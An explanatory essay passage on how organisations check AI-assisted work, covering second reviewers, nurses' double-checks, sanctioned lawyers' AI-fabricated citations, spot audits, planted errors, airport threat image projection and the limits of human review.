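Logs also create privacy risks. Like prompts, a list of the cases a lawyer opened can reveal strategy, because it shows which arguments the lawyer considered and dropped. Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports* warns that discussing AI use in a case may expose strategy and work product to opponents. A newspaper's log could identify a confidential source. Staff may also reasonably object to automatic records of everything they open, which are a form of workplace surveillance.

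Keeping the log private until a dispute arises would avoid much of this exposure. Kang's order already works partly this way. Lawyers who use AI to draft a filing must disclose that in the filing, but they only have to identify the AI-drafted passages if the court asks. A private log could also help an honest lawyer. The one in Delaware had two weeks to reconstruct how he and his colleagues had prepared a brief more than five months earlier. With a log kept at the time, he could have answered most of the court's questions about cite-checking.

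## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

Under four-eyes review, two people must approve an output before anyone uses it. Banks apply the rule to large payments, hospitals to risky medicines and software teams to changes in shared code. In banks, the rule mainly guards against fraud. A second signature helps there even if the signer looks only briefly, because a thief needs an accomplice or a convincing story. Nurses and editors mostly look for honest mistakes, so a second signature helps them only if the second person checks the work.

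### The arithmetic

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors, and the errors the first misses are no harder for the second to find than the rest. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of all errors.

If the second reviewer trusts the first and checks only 30% of the items, the second catches 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of the errors the first missed, and about 24% of all errors get through. If the first reviewer also relaxes and misses half the errors, about 40% get through, compared with 30% for one careful reviewer working alone.

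| Arrangement | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30% | Nothing | 30% |
| Two careful, independent reviewers | 30% | Everything | 9% |
| The second trusts the first | 30% | 30% of items | 24% |
| Both rely on each other | 50% | 30% of items | 40% |

If the first reviewer misses half the errors, the second has to check at least 57% of the items for the pair to do as well as one careful reviewer.

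Two hard-working reviewers can also miss the same error if they check for the same thing. If both confirm only that each cited case exists, neither will find the invented quotations.

### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works without knowing the first one's result. In a primed check, the first nurse hints at what the second should find, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

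In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, which required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses made a primed check of 92.5% of these doses and an independent check of only 1.0%, so a count of completed double-checks would show 93.5% compliance. They skipped or didn't finish the check for the other 6.5%.

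The required checks had no significant link with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checks work better.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, and did so for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they chose to check. This may be because people check more carefully when they have a doubt to settle, or because careful nurses are more likely to ask for a second opinion. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

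Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. In the studies of adult patients, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of the doses that required it. At one children's hospital, nurses followed most steps of the procedure at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation, one of the steps where an independent answer should help most, only 30% of the time.

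One study in the review was a randomised trial with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient. The researchers introduced a wrong dose and a wrong drug. A double-check raised detection of the wrong dose from 9% to 33% and of the wrong drug from 54% to 100%. However, the two groups handled different medicines. The double-checking group had insulin, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rule.

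The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, disputed the review's conclusion. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* points out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double-check. That is some evidence of a benefit, but several of those studies relied on staff to report their own errors. ISMP also objects that most of the studies didn't separate independent checks from primed ones. The later study at the children's hospital did separate them, and found that nurses hardly ever made the independent checks ISMP recommends.

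Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no free colleague all made nurses less likely to double-check properly. Some nurses also thought the check unnecessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes one who said a repeated dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Her hospital required two signatures, and the paper describes the primed checks that produced them as "performative at best".

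People can check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, but none was caught in time. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake.

### Do people relax when someone else is checking too?

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether it occurs when people check the same material one after the other. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

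In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector reduced their effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and the pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected from combining the results of two people working alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter of the experiment the marks stopped, as if the partner had become tired, and the pairs still found 67% of the targets. With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest loss of effort.

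Cymek describes two earlier experiments in which second reviewers reduced their effort more. In one, people looked for errors in a document, a task closer to reviewing an AI draft. The second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In the other, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, but those who couldn't see them did not.

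None of these experiments found that the first reviewer relaxed because a second check would follow. That makes the 24% case in the table more realistic than the 40% case, at least when reviewers work one after the other.

Working at the same time may be worse. In Cymek's earlier experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures, and the pairs did no better than one person alone. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked as hard as those without a partner, and the pairs found more failures. Skitka's flight simulation, in which people also worked side by side, found no significant benefit from a second crew member.

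No published study appears to have tested whether two people find more errors in a language model's output than one. The closest evidence on text comes from the dictated medical notes from 2016, where doctors removed about half of the serious errors that transcriptionists had left. But the doctors had been at the consultations, so they could spot mistakes that a transcriptionist could not.

### Five signatures and no check

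Briefs often carry several lawyers' names, and Rule 11 requires each signer to make a reasonable inquiry. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers signed two briefs. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to find cases, and nobody had checked the results. The briefs contained invented quotations, a case that didn't exist and real cases that didn't support the argument.

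| Signer | What they did before filing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer who drafted the faulty passages | Used ChatGPT twice and didn't check its answers | $5,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at the briefs | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Never looked at the briefs | $3,000 |
| Local counsel | Read both briefs but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |

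The local counsel, a Kansas lawyer who had to sign and file for colleagues from Texas, received the drafts on the day they were due. He had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but this time none of the citations looked wrong to him. Invented citations rarely look wrong, so reading a brief for anything suspicious is a poor second check.

The junior lawyer was in a similar position to some nurses in the simulated trial, whose more experienced colleagues talked them out of acting on a suspicion. He was editing the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience, and nobody expected him to question the case law. The judge found that he too had broken Rule 11, but that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position".

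Each signer had a reason to think someone else had dealt with the problem. The lead lawyer's firm banned AI, and its lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect anyone had used it, but the ban didn't apply to the outside lawyer. The opposing side's lawyers, who had a strong reason to look for errors, found them and listed them in a table.

In a similar case in Delaware federal court, three lawyers broke professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had made up, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two.

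In January 2026, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that a New York lawyer had asked her local co-counsel to "sign and file" a brief that neither had checked. The court fined her $4,000 and required the co-counsel to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

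Lighter penalties give co-signers less reason to check a brief, though it seems fair to punish the person who drafted it more than someone who received it hours before the deadline. In the earlier incentive example, a second check saved the reviewer an expected $20, because the first check had already removed most of the errors. If the second signer faces a fifth of the drafter's fine, as the Kansas local counsel did, the saving drops to $4, while the check costs $40. A court that wants local counsel to act as a second reviewer could instead require drafts to reach them several days before filing.

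### Keeping the two checks independent

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second has the best experimental support. It kept the second person from relaxing in the chemical task, but in Cymek's image experiments the pairs did about equally well whether or not the second inspector saw the first one's marks. A Dutch study of breast screening that she cites found slightly more cancers when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's diagnosis, but also slightly more false alarms. Hiding the verdict is probably worthwhile for AI drafts, because an unnecessary look at a citation does much less harm than an unnecessary hospital visit. Both reviewers need the original draft, since a corrected version reveals what the first one found.

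Comparing two independent reviews also gives an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 14 errors, 10 of them the same. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 14, a detection rate of about 71%. If that rate applies to all the errors, the draft contained about 14 ÷ 0.71, or 20. The two reviewers found 18 between them, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both people find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

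The case for giving reviewers different things to check rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Splitting the work prevents two people from confirming that every case exists while nobody reads the quotations, but it leaves only one person looking for each kind of error. If each misses 30% of their own kind, 30% of all errors get through, compared with 9% when both check everything independently. An organisation that doesn't have time for two full checks may still do better to split the work. The dictated notes offer some support for this, as does *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers. Two different models found more errors than two reviews by the same model, though the gain may have come from one model being better.

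A common remedy for shared responsibility is to name one responsible person, and the Kansas lawyers had effectively done that by giving one lawyer final responsibility for drafting, reviewing and filing both briefs. He was the one who used ChatGPT, so the person named should be someone other than the drafter. Cymek's 2018 experiment supports a different measure, telling each reviewer that they will receive feedback on their own results. A team could do this by recording separately what each person checked and found.

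Organisations can also reserve the second review for high-risk outputs. Both ISMP and Zhao et al. recommend this for medicines, mainly because staff who must double-check everything run out of time to do it properly. Double-checking 1,000 items at 6.4 minutes each takes 107 hours, while double-checking only the riskiest 200 takes about 21. The lower error rate when nurses chose what to double-check fits this advice but doesn't prove it works.

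A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units seems to offer only weak evidence that double-checking reduces errors. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything. If checking fewer drugs led to more errors, units that checked none should have reported the most. The units that checked only high-risk drugs may have been better at noticing and reporting their errors.

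## How can spot audits and planted errors measure checking?

A spot audit is a later, independent check of a sample of approved outputs. One kind, an outcome audit, searches for errors the reviewer missed, for example by looking up every citation in a filed brief. Another, a process audit, tests whether the reviewer did the check, for example by comparing their verification log with an automatic record of the documents they opened.

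Process audits give reviewers a stronger reason to check. Suppose an organisation audits a share *p* of approved outputs and imposes a penalty *F* whenever it finds a skipped check. A reviewer who skips a check saves its cost, *k*, but risks an expected penalty of *pF*. Checking therefore pays when

p > k/F.

If *k* is $40 and *F* is $1,000, auditing just over 4% of outputs is enough. The AI's error rate isn't in the formula, so the incentive doesn't weaken as the model improves. An outcome audit penalises the reviewer only if the output is wrong. At a 2% error rate, with a check that finds 80% of errors, checking would reduce the reviewer's expected penalty by only $16, even if the organisation audited every output.

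The 4% figure assumes that auditors can always tell whether a check took place and that managers always impose the penalty. If auditors recognise half of the skipped checks and managers penalise half of those, the organisation has to audit 16% of outputs. Imposing the penalty every time may be harder than recognising skipped checks, since most American lawyers caught with fabricated citations pay no financial penalty.

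Auditors can check whether someone read an output by asking them about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing how well people understand the AI research they oversee, and warns that they might "cram" in advance or use AI to answer the questions. Cramming before sign-off would do little harm, because reviewers are supposed to study the output then anyway. But a reviewer could also approve an output unread and cram before the audit, so auditors would do best to ask soon after the approval and without notice.

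Raising the penalty may not increase compliance if auditors respond by auditing less. Economists call this the "paradox of penalties" in inspection games, which are models where one side decides whether to obey a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) explains that a larger penalty lowers the audit rate in such a model, while compliance depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose. Later researchers have disputed how well the result holds in repeated games. An organisation can avoid the problem by fixing its audit rate in advance.

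### How many outputs should auditors examine?

An audit can find no faulty outputs even when many exist. If 5% of all outputs were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty ones about 4.6% of the time. Finding none in a sample of 60 therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 5%, at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which puts it at about 3/*n* when a sample of *n* outputs contains no faulty ones.

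The rule assumes that auditors choose the sample at random and recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 60 clean audits are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

Small outcome audits are especially likely to miss skipped checks when the AI is fairly accurate. If 2% of drafts are wrong and nobody checks any of them, a sample of 60 drafts will still contain no errors about 30% of the time. A process audit can detect skipped checks with a much smaller sample. If reviewers skip 30% of their checks, ten process audits will find at least one skipped check about 97% of the time.

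Organisations that want to stop reviewing some outputs need far larger samples. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when that would be justified. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking then stops being worthwhile once the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold, auditors would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only about 17% of the time.

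The auditors' definition of an error can matter more than the size of the sample. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations, some recorded and some written for the study, through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. They had AI models search the notes for errors and then try to refute each error found. Under their strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. When they re-examined about a fifth of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing model raised the share of suspected errors it upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%.

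Clinicians who examined samples agreed that 32 of 33 errors counted under the strict standard were genuine. But one of them, an author of the study, judged that all nine rejected errors in one sample were genuine too. A strict standard can therefore exclude many genuine errors even when nearly all the errors it counts are genuine. Hospitals that want to compare audits from different months or departments need to write down what counts as an error and use the same definition each time.

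### Estimating the detection rate

Outcome audits find errors that reviewers missed, but they don't directly show what share reviewers caught. An organisation can estimate that share by planting a known number of errors. If reviewers find 13 of 20 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 85%, so the team may be missing as few as 15% of errors or as many as 59%. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take about 90 planted errors.

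The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers also found 26 real errors. If they find real and planted errors equally often, the outputs contained about 40 real errors (26 divided by the detection rate of 0.65), and about 14 remain. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the number remaining could be from about 5 to 37.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, particularly if the organisation plants only false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven they missed by deleting information from a paper. People also struggle to notice what a document leaves out, so a hospital that tests its doctors only with invented symptoms would probably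 overestimate how well they review notes.

Planted errors can also change incentives. Yin, Su and Li proposed rewarding people for finding them. Penalties for missing them would work too, but would be less fair than a process audit. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and missing one costs the reviewer $1,000, a reviewer who skips a check loses $50 on average. One who checks properly but finds only 80% of errors still loses $10 per check on average, while a reliable process audit would cost that reviewer nothing. That is a good reason to use planted errors mainly for measurement and training.

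### False bombs at the airport

Airports have the best-documented experience with planted errors. Security officers who screen baggage almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When officers press a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, they examine the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for officers who find too few of the planted images.

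Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They tested how many images an officer has to see before the officer's score is reliable. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the officer, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images in half a year.

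Few offices could test individuals this thoroughly. If a lawyer reviewed 200 drafts a year and 3% of them contained a planted error, the lawyer would see six planted errors a year and need more than 35 years to see 214. Twenty such lawyers would together see 120 in one year, enough to estimate the group's detection rate to within about nine percentage points. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring a department than for ranking its staff.

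Buser and colleagues also used 1,184 covert tests run by the airport, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more planted images were more likely to pass these tests. But officers found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images, so an officer who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

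Some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, a bomb appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it.

The easy bags inflated scores more than the visible flaws did. The same researchers tested 83 officers on these images for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They estimated that the detection rate would fall by about one percentage point if no planted object lay at an odd angle to its surroundings. Leaving out the uncluttered bags lowered the rate by about ten points. An organisation that plants errors in AI drafts should likewise worry more about planting obvious ones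 than about whether each looks perfectly natural.

### Do planted threats keep people alert?

Airports use planted images partly because people miss targets more often when they are rare, and because officers would otherwise get almost no feedback. Both reasons are plausible, but these studies don't compare officers who saw planted images with officers who didn't. Detection at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years. The officers may have become better at the job or come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

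Planted images don't prevent tiredness. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when officers had a heavy workload, even though they saw planted threats throughout. The European Union limits continuous screening to 20 minutes. After a four-month field study, CASRA (2023) suggested that officers in a remote screening room could feasibly screen for 30 to 40 minutes if they were allowed to stop when their concentration faded.

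People who review text may tire differently. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved during a session. The paper suggests that controlling how long they look at each image helps, as does caring about the patient. Lawyers and editors can usually choose how long to spend on a sentence too, unless they have a deadline.

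Buser and colleagues warn that, with instant feedback, officers who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted in it. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests. An editor who has just found the planted error in an article might similarly stop looking for real ones.

### Planted errors in AI output

In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee tested whether people with teaching experience could spot false scores from an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve raters watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters to "verify, don't copy" but didn't mention the planted errors.

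The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught the larger errors more often. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can detect unreliable output instead of accepting it blindly. That is true but generous, since the raters missed more than half of the errors under favourable conditions. The raters had already formed their own opinion of each video, and the planted errors were far more common than errors from a good AI system would be.

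The 10% rate of objections to sound scores also matters. If people with the same abilities reviewed 1,000 scores, of which 20 were wrong, they would catch about nine of the errors and object to 98 sound scores. Only about one objection in twelve would be correct. A test that counts only the planted errors people find would leave out these mistaken objections.

Seeing the AI's assessment helped the raters on scores that the researchers had not altered, where their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researchers had consulted that assessment when they decided on the correct scores.

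These raters did better than the physicians in Biro's 2025 simulation, who missed two thirds of the faulty draft replies, but the tasks differ too much to compare fairly. Greater expertise seems to help. The 2023 experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced readers of medical images also included very experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, these radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then false ones on 12 of 40 mammograms. They rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, a smaller drop than among the inexperienced readers.

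Companies could use such results to decide how much AI output people need to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for finding the smallest amount of human review that meets a reliability target, then testing it on new cases. The paper applies the method to 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but people had to review 39.2% of the first one's cases and 29.6% of the second's to reach a target of 76%. The method takes the quality of the human reviewers as an input, so a company that assumes they catch every error will plan too little review. The company could instead plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch.

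### What the usual dashboards show

Managers more often rely on figures that software collects automatically. Each is cheap, but none measures detection:

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Good AI and careless reviewers both raise it | An outcome audit of approved outputs |
| Time per item | A page can stay open while nobody reads it, and a quick check can be enough | Planted errors, and a record of the sources opened |
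| Share edited | Changes of style count, and a correct draft needs no changes | An audit of whether the edits fixed factual errors |
| Override rate | People can reject sound advice to look independent | The accuracy of both accepted and rejected outputs |

Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them is checking, and only an audit would tell them apart. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all outputs. A reviewer who rejects one output in fifty at random also approves 98%, but lets through nearly every error.

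Very short review times, such as the 1.2 seconds per case reported at Cigna, are more informative than longer ones. Managers also tend to treat a fall in review time as an improvement. In Lijo's model, someone who underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of ten can appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted.

Lijo proposes reporting time saved together with the extra errors that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Counting the extra errors requires an independent audit of work finished with and without the tool.

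Researchers often measure the share of AI output that reviewers edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and describes message length and edit distance, a count of the changes between draft and final text, as common measures. Neither measures how important a change is. Correcting a tenfold error in a dose may change fewer words than making a greeting friendlier.

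Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many AI-drafted notes physicians edit heavily or leave alone, to detect early whether physicians have become less vigilant. A sudden change would be worth investigating. But physicians would also make fewer edits if the AI scribe improved, so a hospital should audit some notes before it blames them.

An override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject. Setting a target for it would be a mistake, because the freelancers in Almog's experiment became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they had followed the AI.

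### Risks of planting errors

The worst risk is that a planted error ends up in real use. To avoid this, airports remove the false image and show the bag again. Software could also hold a draft until it has restored the original text, but a colleague may already have copied the false passage into another document. A law firm that filed a citation it had planted would have fabricated it deliberately. For court filings and drug doses, it is safer to plant errors in copies of old work and mix these copies into the reviewer's queue.

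Staff may also resent being tricked, especially if managers use the results to punish them. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance that it plants errors, without saying where. The airport officers in Buser's study knew about the planted images, and the measure still predicted their results in covert tests. Secrecy would also be hard to keep once reviewers started finding errors that their managers already knew about.

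Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of looking for real ones. The best defence is probably to reuse mistakes the AI has made, include omissions, and replace the planted errors before they become familiar. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average detection rate approaches 90%. At that point most officers get similar scores, so the test no longer distinguishes good officers from mediocre ones.

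### Audits in practice

Several organisations have audited AI-assisted work. Some, like CNET with its AI-drafted articles, did so only after someone else found a mistake. ACL checked the references in papers it had already accepted, which was closer to a routine outcome audit. ICML used hidden phrases to test whether reviewers had used AI, but this didn't measure whether they had checked its output.

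UC Davis Health planned its assessment as part of its trial of an AI scribe. Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to rate ten draft notes on each of two days, which would have produced 620 ratings. They received 356, or 57%, despite sending regular reminders and using a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. A hospital that relies on busy clinicians to audit their own notes may therefore have trouble getting them to complete the audit, in addition to following the review rule.

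These ratings covered only the scribe's drafts. To measure how well physicians correct them, auditors would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated notes.

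## When does human review add little or do harm?

A universal review rule requires a person to check every AI output, however low the stakes or reliable the system. The case against such rules is that review takes time, while its benefit shrinks as AI improves, and review can even do harm. Reviewers may spoil a good draft, repeat the whole analysis to judge it, or do by hand what software does better. The rule can also make managers trust a system more than they should, as Ben Green argued about government algorithms.

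### People can make good output worse

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that resembled their normal work and took about 26 minutes on average. Each person randomly received access to one of 13 language models or to none. Experts with over five years' experience graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's $15 payment.

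Merali compared quality on the self-contained tasks, which needed no outside tools. People averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The experts also graded 109 answers that 11 models had produced alone. People with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they used, which was better than the weaker models alone (about 3.3 to 3.7) but well below the strongest models alone (about 5 to 6).

That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised the model's own grade by about 0.51 points. For people working with the models, the estimated change was −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3.

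Merali's experiment can't establish the paper's conclusion that participants actively degraded the best models' work. Participants worked with a chatbot instead of receiving its finished answer, so some may have given it poor instructions or used it for only part of the task. A direct test would be to give people the model's complete answer and grade it before and after they edited it.

The experiment didn't test a review rule either. The grades measured overall quality, so someone could have removed a dangerous error and still lowered the grade by cutting good analysis. One task resembled review, because managers had to correct a junior analyst's report against two International Monetary Fund documents. Merali classed it as a task that needed outside tools, so the quality comparison didn't include it.

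*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about editing, based on every keystroke from 869 sessions in which people revised abstracts of computer science papers. Some abstracts were written by AI and some by the papers' authors. People tended to improve the weakest passages and make the best ones worse. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since a passage with an unusually high score will often score closer to the average after any change. The scores measured qualities of the writing, such as coherence, and not whether it was true. Language models also made the best abstracts worse, so replacing the human editor with a model would not solve the problem.

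An organisation could reduce the damage by asking reviewers to mark factual errors and leave sound text alone. For example, a lawyer checking whether a quotation appears in a case doesn't need to rewrite the paragraph around it.

### When better AI justifies less review

In Qi and Wang's model, people who overrate the AI check its work too little. People who judge the AI correctly also check less as it improves, but the combined results of person and AI get better. Qi and Wang assume that reviewers can fix errors in a draft but never make it worse.

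The model also implies a point at which people should stop reviewing. Let *f* be the share of projects on which the AI fails. A worker spends *t*₀ units of time setting up each project and *t* units reviewing it, which leaves a share *f*e^(−*t*) as failures. With fixed working hours, the worker completes the most successful projects by maximising

(1 − *f*e^(−*t*)) / (*t* + *t*₀).

The best choice is no review if *f*, the share of projects on which the AI fails, is at or below 1/(1 + *t*₀). Here *t*₀ is the time it takes to set up a project, measured in units long enough for a reviewer to repair 63% of failures. If that unit is ten minutes and setup also takes ten minutes, the worker should skip review whenever the AI fails on half its projects or fewer, because starting another project is a better use of the time.

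That threshold is so high because a failed project in the model earns nothing and causes no harm. If each failure also wiped out the value of nine successes, the threshold would fall from 50% to 5%. The model therefore supports skipping review of advertising slogans much more than of drug doses. Qi and Wang also find that a firm wants more review than its workers choose, because the firm pays for the AI on every project the workers start.

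### What experiments on people and AI found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. On average, the person and the AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

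The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In the same researchers' test on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

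Most of those experiments predate widespread use of chatbots. An update limited to generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

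These averages are a good reason not to assume that adding a person helps, but a weaker reason to remove the person, because an employer often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better at a task. Averages also give little weight to rare disasters, so a reviewer who slightly worsens 99 routine answers but stops one fatal overdose would score poorly in most of these experiments. The 2026 results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

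### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review of general-purpose AI often defeats its own purpose. In policing, for example, an older system might produce a risk score, which an officer would weigh against facts the system didn't have. A language model can instead write the whole analysis, such as a summary of the evidence in a case. To find an error in that summary, the officer must either already know the right answer, in which case the summary wasn't needed, or work it out from the evidence, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

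The argument is strongest for omissions. If an AI condenses 400 pages of witness statements into two and leaves out an alibi, an officer can't discover the omission by reading only the summary. At two minutes a page, reading the statements takes more than 13 hours, whether the officer is checking a summary or writing one.

Many errors take much less time to find than the original work took to do. A lawyer might spend two hours finding a case that supports an unusual argument, and someone else could open it and read the cited passage in ten minutes. Visit notes are also quick to check, because the doctor was in the room. That helps explain why the Melbourne study of AI scribes still estimated a time saving after allowing for reading time.

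Review can also be worthwhile when it saves no time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, compared clinicians who edited AI drafts with clinicians who wrote the documents themselves. The main analyses found no significant difference in time, but the edited drafts generally scored higher for quality.

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of AI until researchers have tested it on specific policing tasks. They don't conclude that forces should use it without review. If an organisation can't check an important output properly, it can decide not to use AI to produce that output.

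### Checks that software can do

Courts have been reluctant to accept software in place of a person, as the ruling in *Smith* showed. But a program can look up 1,000 citations without getting tired or assuming that a colleague has already checked them.

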